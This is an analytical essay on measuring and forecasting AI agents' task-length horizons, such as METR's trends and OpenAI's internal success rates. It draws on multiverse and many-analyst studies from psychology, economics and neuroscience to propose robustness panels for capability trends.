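Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought an eight-hour horizon might arrive by August 2025, but it took until February 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Extending GPT-5's original 137-minute horizon at the 135-day rate gives 5.8 hours for Opus 4.6. This is about half the central estimate but within METR's interval, and it is closer to the central estimate than the projection from o1 at METR's long-run rate.

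Across a wider range of predictions, most forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. What they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own March 2025 figures for a "continuation of trend" also underestimated progress.

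All the forecasts were scored against the same 18 months of AI progress, so their scores are not fully independent. For judging skill, that period is close to a single observation. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious groups would have scored better than the others even if they were no more skilled.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Better predictions of METR's later measurements do not show that the measured ability carries over to ordinary work. For that, the most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for coding agents on tasks that its researchers handed to them:

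| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

According to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company first measured success with an AI classifier, which judged whether the agent had completed each task and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome, and its chart omitted any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated the method for November, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes the new rates as covering work done without human intervention.

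These percentages differ from METR's horizons in how tasks are timed and selected. METR timed newcomers on many of its tasks, while OpenAI's times are all estimates. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the code, its times will be shorter than METR's for the same work. METR checks that its tasks have clear instructions, whereas a busy researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible. METR also gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers decide what to delegate each month.

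OpenAI warned that part of the rise might come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This is plausible because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Only a large shift in the mix of tasks could explain the whole rise, though. If those were the only two kinds of task and agents had not improved at either, monitoring's share of the work would have had to grow by 43 percentage points to raise the average by 23. Selection can also hide improvement. OpenAI's September post reports that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work over time, and if requests within a time band also became harder, the results would understate how much agents improved.

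### Naam's case against the trend

Ramez Naam argues that AI agents handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that they are improving more slowly. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. For comparison, Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style 80% horizons, at one doubling for about every five index points. The resulting benchmark horizons are 33 times the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

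Naam is largely right about the level of capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by Hong (2026), supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met its standard for an employee.

But Naam accepts that METR's use of newcomers' times could explain up to a tenfold gap. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten leaves a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings, which is about seven months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The benchmark figure is extrapolated from an index, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of a contradiction.

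Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasts, and it depends heavily on the success threshold. The four percentages that OpenAI published show why. If each band is represented by its geometric midpoint, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, the two bands are one doubling apart, so the slope of the success-rate curve is the difference between their log-odds.

1. In March, 23% and 13% correspond to log-odds of −1.21 and −1.90. The slope is 0.69 per doubling of task length.
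2. In October, 46% and 35% correspond to −0.16 and −0.62. The slope is 0.46.
3. Extending each month's line to log-odds of 0 gives the 50% horizon, and extending it to 1.39 gives the 80% horizon.
4. Alternatively, both months can share the average slope of 0.58. The log-odds rose by 1.16 on average, which is then 2.0 doublings in seven months at every threshold.

| Reading of the same four percentages | March | October | Doubling time |
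|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, a slope for each month | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, a slope for each month | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Any threshold, one shared slope | | | 3.5 months |

OpenAI's agents hardly improved at the 80% threshold, much as Naam found, but at 50% they improved about as fast as METR's models. With one shared slope, the form that best predicted METR's own held-out results, they improved even faster. The calculation is crude, since most of these horizons lie far outside the two bands and depend on extending a line through two points. Its 80% horizon for October matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because only Naam's figure is adjusted for bad requests. OpenAI's results on shorter tasks would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon. Still, the table shows that the same data can produce rapid growth at one threshold and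 almost none at another.

Bad requests can also make the measured 80% horizon much too short. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which doubles the required odds of success from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. With METR's average slope, the measured horizon is then 2.2 times too short. If 15% are impossible, the required odds are 16 to 1 and the horizon is five times too short. Naam's adjustment is therefore necessary, but small errors in the assumed share of bad requests change the adjusted horizon a lot. If the share varied from month to month, it could also create false growth or hide real growth.

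The best reply to Naam is that OpenAI's data contradict a literal reading of METR's hours much more than they contradict the pace of improvement. Success rates on the longer tasks at least roughly doubled in seven months. Naam's argument is still strong for anyone who needs dependable work, because the 80% horizon is closer to what they need and there is little sign that it grew quickly. But an agent with a low 80% horizon can still be useful. In an OpenAI survey that Infobae reported, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

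OpenAI's descriptions of its systems show how much the success threshold can change an impression of their abilities. In September it announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were succeeding at about a third of tasks that take four to eight hours. The announcement is consistent with that success rate because a system can be capable of a task without completing it reliably.

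### Choosing a winner afterwards

Progress on METR's tasks since April 2025 has been faster than the seven-month trend and slower than AI 2027 forecast. In OpenAI's data, success on real research tasks has also risen quickly, but at a much lower level. Adopting whichever specification did best would start a new search, in which one specification can fit well by chance. If 20 forecasters have no skill and their predictions scatter around the eventual horizon with a standard deviation of one doubling, the chance that at least one of them lands within 10% of it is about 90%.

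The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved to METR's newer suite, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to the data, and cut the estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. These were sensible responses to evidence, but the models that helped to set the new rates can't also be used to test them. Testing them requires models measured after April 2026.

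Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a subjective impression rather than a measured rate. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for an "automated coder" from three years to one because Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. At one doubling every four months, lowering the requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

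By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw two "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from time horizons: nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to automated coding, and people disagree strongly about whether growth will accelerate. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

New measurements will be slow to settle the disagreement about acceleration. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the forecast date for the one-month horizon differs by only two months from the date under steady growth. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than a year of progress at 131 days per doubling, so measuring a single new model could not show which forecast was right. A test would need several models and a suite that can measure performance on month-long tasks.

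## What happened when other sciences ran every reasonable analysis

Testing a forecast against later models can take years, but checking how much a result depends on the analyst's choices is quicker because it needs only existing data. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have done this in two ways. In a multiverse analysis, one team runs every specification it considers reasonable and reports all the results. In a many-analyst study, independent teams get the same data and question, and each chooses its own analysis.

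### One team runs every specification

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with two published surveys on fertility during the menstrual cycle. The original researchers had found that, at high fertility, single women reported being less religious and women in relationships reported being more religious. Steegen and colleagues reanalysed the surveys in four steps.

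1. They listed five choices in preparing the data: which days of the cycle count as fertile, how to estimate the next period, who counts as single, and two rules for excluding participants. Where possible, they took the options from earlier papers by the same researchers.
2. They combined the options, which gave 180 versions of the first survey and 270 of the second. Dropping contradictory combinations left 120 and 210.
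3. They ran the original statistical test on every version.
4. They plotted all the p-values and looked for the choices that separated significant results from the rest.

The original researchers reported a p-value of 0.012 for religiosity in the first survey, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a significant result. In the second survey, 42% of the versions did. For social attitudes, voting and campaign donations, the share was between 46% and 57%.

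Much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer on the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner". The effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant when women who chose it were counted as single, and almost never when they were counted as being in a relationship. Fixing the analysis in advance would not have revealed this problem. A clearer question would have removed the choice and cut both multiverses to a third of their size.

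### A significance test for the whole set

Steegen and colleagues set no threshold for calling a result robust. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a formal test in *Specification Curve* (2015), a draft of their 2020 article *Specification curve analysis*. Their main example was a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the names sound less threatening. Four published critiques had each proposed different specifications under which the effect disappeared.

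1. List the specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. For the hurricanes there were 1,728.
2. Estimate them all and plot the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which choices produced each one. This plot is the specification curve. The hurricane estimates ran from one fewer death to 12 more for a feminine name.
3. Shuffle the names among the storms at random, so that any true link between name and deaths disappears, and run all 1,728 specifications again. Repeat this 500 times, and count how often the shuffled data give a curve at least as extreme as the real one.

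The third step summarises each curve with a single number, and Simonsohn and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. They also applied the test to an experiment in which researchers sent employers fictitious CVs with distinctively Black names or other names. Each cell below gives the result and its p-value.

| Claim | Median estimate | Predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
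| Feminine hurricanes kill more people | 1.6 more deaths (0.46) | 1,704 of 1,728 (0.16) | 37 of 1,728 (0.85) |
| Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (below 0.002) | 90 of 90 (0.125) | 85 of 90 (below 0.002) |
| Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (0.03) | 79 of 90 (0.13) | 13 of 90 (0.16) |

The hurricane specifications all use the same storms, so they tend to agree on the sign even after the names are shuffled. This makes it less impressive that nearly 99% of them have the predicted sign. In the callback study, all 90 specifications agree on the sign, but they also agreed in a quarter of the shuffled data sets. Simonsohn and colleagues count these exact ties as half, which gives a p-value of 0.125. The evidence for discrimination comes from the size of the effect and the number of significant results.

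The test shows only whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect, not how large the effect is or which specification is best.

### Extreme bounds in economics

Economists had tried something similar decades earlier with extreme bounds analysis, which Edward Leamer proposed in the 1980s. An analyst fits a separate regression for each possible combination of control variables. As Simonsohn and colleagues describe it, a relationship counts as robust only if it is significant in every regression.

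Almost no finding passes this rule, because one failed specification is enough to reject it. Suppose an effect is real and each specification has a 95% chance of detecting it. If the specifications were independent, the effect would pass all 20 of them 36% of the time and all 100 of them 0.6% of the time. When specifications share data, the chance of passing falls more slowly, but adding a specification can never raise it. Even the callback result would fail, since 5 of its 90 specifications were not significant.

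Xavier Sala-i-Martin relaxed the rule in a 1997 paper, "I just ran two million regressions". A relationship passed if a weighted average of the test statistics was significant, so one poor regression could no longer disqualify it. This method requires the analyst to decide how much weight to give each regression.

Simonsohn and colleagues also object that extreme bounds analysis varies only the control variables. Adding a control often changes the question. For example, the effect of education on income means something different once the analyst holds occupation constant, because education raises income partly by leading to better occupations.

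### Twenty-nine teams and one soccer data set

A multiverse contains only the specifications that one team thought of. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Each team analysed the data alone, then commented on other teams' methods without seeing their results. The teams could revise their analyses before submitting final reports and discussing them as a group. Analysts familiar with each technique then reviewed the methods again.

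The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect.

The full range makes most of the teams look further apart than they were. More than half of them got a ratio between 1.21 and 1.39, and the highest estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 79.

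Differences in expertise explained little of the spread in results. The more expert teams had a median estimate of 1.39 and the others 1.30, with similar variation in both groups. Analyses that other teams rated highly had nearly the same median as those they rated lower (1.31 and 1.28). The teams' beliefs before they saw the data were also not significantly related to their results.

The choice of controls was a more promising explanation, since the 29 teams used 21 different combinations. One team leader found that controlling for a player's league and club might account for some of the non-significant results. Those controls were questionable because the dataset listed each player's club at the time of data collection, rather than at the time the referee showed the card.

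The teams chose different controls because the question was ambiguous. It could refer to a simple difference in how often players get red cards, which requires no controls, or to discrimination, which requires comparing players who are alike in other ways, such as position. Three teams used no controls beyond the number of games, and one used seven.

Two sociologists later reanalysed the data, asking only whether referees discriminate. They ran 486 models with different controls and different ways of coding them. The odds ratios had a median of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 0.06, compared with 0.45 among the original teams, or about 0.18 without the two highest estimates. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from teams answering different questions. The close agreement among the 486 models does not prove that referees discriminate, because none of them could account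 for missing information such as the exact minutes each player spent on the field.

### Brain scans and immigration

In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a particular brain region was related to some feature of the task. No two teams used the same sequence of processing steps. Their answers varied considerably, and the variation was related to several features of their methods.

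Teams sometimes reached different answers even when their maps of brain activity were very similar at an intermediate stage of the analysis. Yes-or-no answers can exaggerate disagreement because two nearly identical estimates can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

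The widest disagreement came from a study of immigration. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for government social policies. All the teams had the same survey data from many countries, but their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

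Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained. In a 2021 preprint of the paper, they reported that 107 recorded decisions explained at most 2.6% of the variation in effect sizes, and that the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained even less.

The unexplained variation must still come from the teams' decisions, either from ones that nobody recorded or from the way decisions combine, because a team's estimate follows from its data and its code. Suppose there are two choices, each with options A and B, and the estimate is +1 if a team picks the same letter twice and −1 if it picks different letters. Neither choice alone explains any of the variation, but the two together explain all of it. With 107 decisions and only 73 teams, most combinations occur too rarely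 for anyone to detect such a pattern. A multiverse analysis can detect it among the choices on its list, because one team runs every combination of them.

### When the specifications answer different questions

Running every combination creates a different problem if some of the options should not be there. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, argue that many multiverses treat choices as arbitrary when they are not. They recommend sorting the choices before running anything:

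- **Equivalent options** measure the same thing about equally well, such as two common cut-offs for outliers. They belong together in one multiverse.
- **Non-equivalent options** estimate different effects, or one option is clearly less accurate. The analyst should leave out the inferior ones or analyse them separately.
- **Uncertain options** may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. The analyst should run a separate multiverse for each and treat the comparison as exploratory.

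They demonstrate the danger with simulated data on 300 people, where inflammation has a true direct effect of 0.20 on depression. Combining 19 measures of inflammation, 16 sets of controls and four rules for outliers gives 1,216 specifications. The estimates run from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01, and only 27% are statistically significant. Anyone relying on the median would conclude that inflammation has no effect.

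The main reason is that half the specifications control for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Among people who are equally tired, those with more inflammation tend to be less depressed, because inflammation already accounts for some of their tiredness. Controlling for fatigue therefore cancels out the true effect.

Del Giudice and Gangestad then sorted the choices and kept two sets of six specifications. Without fatigue as a control, all six estimates were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16. (They fell short of 0.20 because the measures of inflammation were imperfect.) Controlling for fatigue gave estimates between −0.04 and 0.01, none of them significant. The 1,216 results therefore varied largely because of one question about what causes fatigue. That question could not be settled with these data, because both causal assumptions fitted them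 equally well.

A few choices with unsound options can make most combinations in a multiverse analysis unsound. If each of five choices has two options and only one is sound, 1 in 32 combinations is sound throughout. With three options per choice, it is 1 in 243. One multiverse analysis of teenagers' well-being and digital technology included more than 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one of these questionnaires has a reliability of 0.14, compared with 0.80 for all 25 items.

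A badly chosen list can also hide disagreement. Suppose one option always gives a significant result and the alternative never does. In a multiverse with one version of each, half the results are significant, but adding eight near-copies of the first option raises that share to 90%. The share of specifications that agree therefore depends on how many versions of each option the analyst includes, so it is not the probability that a claim is true.

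### Who decides what is reasonable

The inventors of these methods accept part of this criticism. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude specifications they consider invalid or redundant, and they expect researchers to disagree about which those are. In their view, a specification curve shows whether two researchers disagree about which methods are valid or have merely reported different results from the same set of valid methods. Steegen and colleagues would keep every plausible option, even the less plausible ones, and let readers argue about which results to trust. They concede that the list of options is subjective but think reporting a single arbitrary result is more misleading.

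Sorting the choices brings back some of the freedom that a multiverse was meant to remove, because an analyst who dislikes a result can declare the specifications behind it non-equivalent. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that analysts must justify each decision with evidence or theory. This makes abuse easier to spot, but a clever analyst can find a justification after seeing the results. Publishing the list of specifications in advance, as Simonsohn and colleagues suggest, is better protection. Many choices will still be hard to classify. In *Multicurious*, a recent guide to multiverse analysis, Short and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale.

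Another safeguard is to collect the analysis options from many researchers. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) points out that the team running a multiverse can still add or omit options selectively, and sets out a procedure for crowdsourcing them. This keeps the variety of a many-analyst study while allowing one team to run all the combinations. It doesn't fix a vague research question, though, because contributors may each interpret it differently. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, likewise attribute some of the variation in many-analyst studies to pitfalls that researchers can avoid.

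Newer statistical methods do more than the joint test. Post-selection inference in multiverse analysis, a 2024 method, lets researchers identify which individual specifications show an effect while limiting the chance of even one false claim across the whole set. For brain imaging, *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops ways to combine results from the same scans and applies them to maps from 55 of the 70 teams. An ordinary meta-analysis would treat the 55 maps as independent evidence, although they all come from the same 108 people. The new methods assume that every team's processing was correct, so they cannot correct for a mistake that many teams share.

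### Multiverse studies in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have used multiverse analysis to study how they train and evaluate models. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) calculated fairness scores for a system that predicts who has public health coverage, using different combinations of decisions about its design and evaluation. Changing only the evaluation could give the same model very different scores, so a developer could make a discriminatory system look fair.

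Running every combination often takes too much computation when each one requires training a new model. Bell and colleagues instead ran a selection of combinations and used a statistical model to estimate the results of the others in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022). They applied this method to conflicting claims about which training algorithms work best. The estimates are less certain for combinations very unlike any they ran.

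## Building a robustness panel for a capability trend

A robustness panel is a published table or chart that shows one headline result, such as a doubling time or a forecast date, under a stated list of specifications. It is a multiverse analysis applied to a single result. The closest existing example for AI capabilities is a sensitivity chart in METR's 2025 paper, which shows how the forecast date for a one-month time horizon moves when the data or the method changes.

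### METR's chart of forecast dates

For each row of the chart, Kwa and colleagues perturbed the data 10,000 times and recalculated the date. Three rows resample the tasks, the runs and the models. Another row multiplies each task's length by a random factor that reflects the spread in human times. One row covers choices of method, and the chart also shows the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone. The boxes mark the middle 50% of the dates, and the whiskers mark the middle 80%.

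The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The 2024–2025 trend put the median in 2027 or even late 2026. Changing the fit window therefore moved the date by about the width of the interval, although Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on seven models.

The row for choices of method uses 10,000 perturbations but covers only ten combinations of weighting and regularisation. METR varied whether it gave large task families less weight, and it set the penalty on steep curves to values between 0.01 and 0.2. If nothing else varies in that row, the 10,000 perturbations can produce at most ten different dates.

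All ten combinations also include a penalty, which METR later removed as a mistake. If the penalty setting is the inverse of the constant C in METR's fitting formula, as is usual, the published method used 0.1 and the weakest alternative used 0.01. The ten combinations were a reasonable test for the models of early 2025, but repeating the test for each new model might have exposed the problem before March 2026.

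The chart leaves out the success threshold, the success-rate curve, the growth curve, the averaging of human times, the scoring cut-off and the agent software. Resampling also can't show the effect of tasks outside the suite. Kwa and colleagues tried several other changes, such as using estimated training dates instead of release dates and assuming a different mix of task lengths, but the chart gives no forecast dates for these. They attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to differences between the tasks and real work, neither of which the chart covers.

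Most rows also vary one source of error while holding everything else fixed, so a chart like this won't show any effect that appears only when two choices change together.

### From a list of choices to a panel

The methods that other sciences use for multiverse analysis suggest a procedure for a capability trend.

1. State the quantity to be estimated. One example is the date on which the best public model reaches a 50% horizon of 167 hours on software tasks, timed with skilled people who are new to each project. A doubling time works less well as a target if some of the growth curves accelerate, because an accelerating curve has no single doubling time.
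2. List the options for each choice, with a reason for each.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or that duplicate others. GPT-2 cannot have a horizon on a suite without very short tasks, so that suite cannot go with a window from 2019. If all models share one slope, the 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time and count as one result.
4. Separate the options that change the question from those that change only the method.
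5. Run all the remaining combinations and keep a record of those that fail.
6. Plot every result with its own confidence interval, and mark underneath which options produced it.
7. Report how much of the spread each choice accounts for.

The first step matters because results belong on the same chart only if they estimate the same thing. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) includes this requirement by defining a multiverse as a finite set of probability distributions over one common output. Distributions also preserve each result's sampling error, which a plot of point estimates omits.

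The fourth step needs the most judgement. One way to sort the main choices, when the aim is a forecast, is:

| Choice | What changing it does | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Success threshold | Asks about more or less reliable work | A separate panel for each threshold |
| Human cohort | Changes whose hour is the unit | A separate panel for each cohort |
| Task suite | May ask about a different kind of work | One panel only if the stated target covers both suites |
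| Fit window | Changes which evidence counts towards the current pace | One panel |
| Success-rate curve | Changes the method | One panel |
| Growth curve | Changes an assumption about the future | Results side by side, without an average |

If the goal is instead to describe the past, fit windows starting in 2019 and 2024 measure two different quantities, the average pace since each date. A gap between them is then a finding about how the pace changed.

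Failed fits belong in the record because fits rarely fail at random. When METR added noise to task lengths, its local regression curves for Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes never fell to 50%, so those fits gave no time horizon. Dropping them would leave only the fits that produced a finite horizon. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a reanalysis of children's friendships, where some combinations of analysis choices included fewer classrooms. It splits the plotted results by the number of classrooms, and a panel of AI trends could split them by the number of models in each fit.

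The same reanalysis shows how the last step can help readers identify which choice to debate. One of the original study's conclusions held up under the alternatives. Another, that children with similar levels of helpful behaviour are more likely to be friends, depended heavily on how the analyst measured similarity. Using squared differences gave much smaller estimates.

*Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that the length of the period studied was the most influential decision, changing the outcome in 86.3% of the combinations. With less than a year of data, small changes to the period could reverse a conclusion or stop the model from fitting. Results varied less over longer periods, but a long period gives unrelated changes more time to distort the comparison. Forecasters face the same trade-off when they choose a fit window.

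Some evidence suggests that these checks catch false results. According to *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026), Muñoz and Young (2018) simulated analysts who chose from 50 candidate variables by statistical significance, using 100 observations. This produced false positives 11.3% of the time, and screening for robustness cut the rate to 4.4%. A capability trend has no equivalent pass-or-fail test because nobody doubts that horizons have grown. A panel can only show how much the estimated pace of growth depends on the analyst's choices.

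### Six doubling times

METR's published results are enough for a small panel with two task suites and three fit windows. The dates below come from extending each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the same suite.

| Task suite | Models since | Doubling time (days) | Natural logarithm | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks | 2019 | 195.8 | 5.277 | August 2028 |
| 170 tasks | 2023 | 165.3 | 5.108 | March 2028 |
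| 170 tasks | 2024 | 108.9 | 4.690 | June 2027 |
| 228 tasks | 2019 | 196.5 | 5.281 | July 2028 |
| 228 tasks | 2023 | 130.8 | 4.874 | September 2027 |
| 228 tasks | 2024 | 88.6 | 4.484 | February 2027 |

The longest doubling time is 2.2 times the shortest, and the dates span 18 months. Taking logarithms of the doubling times makes it easy to divide their spread between the two choices, because equal ratios become equal differences.

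1. The average of all six logarithms is 4.952.
2. The averages for the three windows are 5.279, 4.991 and 4.587. The first and last differ by 0.692, a factor of 2.0.
3. The averages for the two suites are 5.025 and 4.879. They differ by 0.146, so doubling times are about 14% shorter on the larger suite.
4. The squared distances of the six logarithms from 4.952 add up to 0.531.
5. Replacing each logarithm with its window's average leaves 0.483 of that sum, or 91%. Replacing each with its suite's average leaves 0.032, or 6%. The remaining 3% comes from particular pairings of suite and window.

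The window therefore moves the result much more than the suite does. The pairings matter too, despite their small share. With a window starting in 2023 or 2024, the new suite shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, but with METR's original window it lengthens it by 0.4%. An analyst who started from METR's original specification and changed one thing at a time would see only the 0.4% change and conclude that the suite hardly matters. They would also miss the 88.6-day result, which requires changing both.

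These percentages depend on which options the panel includes as much as on the trend itself. Dropping the 2024 window lowers the share due to the choice of window from 91% to 75%. The share due to the choice of task suite is low partly because the two suites have most of their tasks in common. Time horizons doubled about twice as fast on SWE-bench Verified as on METR's own tasks, so adding that benchmark to the panel could make the choice of tasks look about as important as the choice of window.

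*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* offers a way to compare this spread with ordinary sampling error. It divides the average estimate by a total standard error,

√(average squared standard error + variance between specifications)

The six doubling times correspond to an average of 2.7 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.83 between specifications. METR published intervals for three of the six, and these imply a typical standard error of 0.25. Combining the two gives a total uncertainty of 0.86, and the ratio of the average to this total is 3.1. About 92% of the combined variance comes from differences between specifications, which METR's individual intervals leave out. The ratio is high enough to confirm that horizons are growing, but 2.7 plus or minus 0.86 is a wide range for forecasting how fast.

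### How much each result should count

The simplest summary gives all six results equal weight. Averaging their logarithms gives 4.952, which corresponds to 141 days. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* also uses an unweighted average, on the grounds that a multiverse has no privileged specification.

An equal-weight average depends on how finely the analyst divides the options. Adding windows that start in 2020 and 2021, each giving 196 days on both suites, would raise the average from 141 to 161 days, even though they would mostly repeat the evidence from the window that starts in 2019.

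Weighting options by predictive accuracy favours methods that have worked. If the analyst treats near-copies as one option, repeating a method does not give it extra weight. Alexander Barry's comparison of success-rate curves for METR gives a good reason to prefer one slope for all models. But analysts can compare accuracy only between options that predict the same data. They cannot use it to rank the two suites, which contain different tasks, or to determine whether a reader should care about 50% or 80% success.

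Predictive weights can also favor one statistical model far too strongly. A common formula makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the model's predictive score. Jonas Moss's four growth curves differed by up to six points on such a score, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. The formula would give the best curve about 400 (e⁶) times the weight of the worst. The weights would also be based on accuracy for existing AI models, although the curves disagree mainly about the distant future.

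A plain range, here 89 to 196.5 days, needs no weights, and adding near-copies of an option doesn't change it. However, one unsound option can set either end, and adding options can widen the range but never narrow it. The range is also not a probability interval. The true pace could lie outside it, and it doesn't show whether 100 days is more likely than 190.

A robustness panel for a capability trend should present the range and the individual results first, so readers can see which choices produced the extremes. Predictive weights are useful within a single choice, such as the success-rate curve, where all the options predict the same runs. An overall average adds little, and anyone who publishes one should also publish the weights.

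### Errors that no listed specification reveals

All six doubling times date from January 2026, before METR removed the mistaken penalty on steep curves, so all six contain that error. It probably had only a small effect on the doubling time, but the panel did not reveal it because every specification included the penalty.

Another weakness of both trends since 2019 is that they rely on substitutes for two older models. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 before METR ran its tests, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available models, which OpenAI had advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the substitutes were better or worse than the originals, both trends are wrong in the same direction.

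A larger gap is that the panel leaves out tasks METR didn't build. On the machine-learning problems in *WeirdML time horizons*, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 37.7 hours, and horizons double every 4.8 months. Reaching a one-month horizon would take another 2.1 doublings, or about ten months from the model's release in February 2026. That gives a date of December 2026, two months before the earliest in the panel. The date is shaky because language models estimated how long the tasks take people, but it shows that a panel limited to METR's suites can miss plausible results on either side of its range.

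The choice of human cohort raises the same problem. Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its peers. Reanalyzing their times can't show how other people would have performed. If another group worked twice as fast on every task, the forecast date would be three to six and a half months later at the growth rates in the panel.

The person who compiles a panel can also choose its contents to favor a conclusion. They can make the trend look stable by adding a dozen nearly identical curves and leaving out a task suite that shows a different trend, or make it look fragile by including a time window with only three models. Readers may not see these choices, and they may trust the panel more than a single trend line because it looks thorough.

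### Rules set before the results arrive

Rules made in advance can limit this second search. The simplest rule is to freeze a set of tasks. A trend fitted only to the tasks that appear unchanged in both of METR's suites would show how much of the new pace came from changes to the suite. But a frozen suite eventually stops distinguishing the best models. METR called its enlarged suite nearly saturated within weeks of introducing it, so an evaluator needs both a frozen set and a supply of new tasks.

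When a task suite changes, the evaluator can run the same models on the old and new versions, as METR did for some of its models. Time horizons rose by an average of 23% for the five leading 2025 models that METR remeasured, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator who retested only those five might have concluded that the revision had shifted the level of the trend, and scaled up the old estimates to match. But horizons fell sharply for the two versions of GPT-4, which showed that the slope had changed too. A useful set of retests therefore includes old, weak models, and the evaluator has to run them before their developers withdraw them, as METR did with o1-preview.

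Pre-registration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data. For a capability trend, a plan would need to fix at least the following:

- the date assigned to each model, such as its first public announcement
- which models count, and what happens to a model that ties the record
- the start of the main fit window, and how many new models would justify a second one
- the success-rate curve, the growth curve and the threshold
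- the rules for rescoring a run

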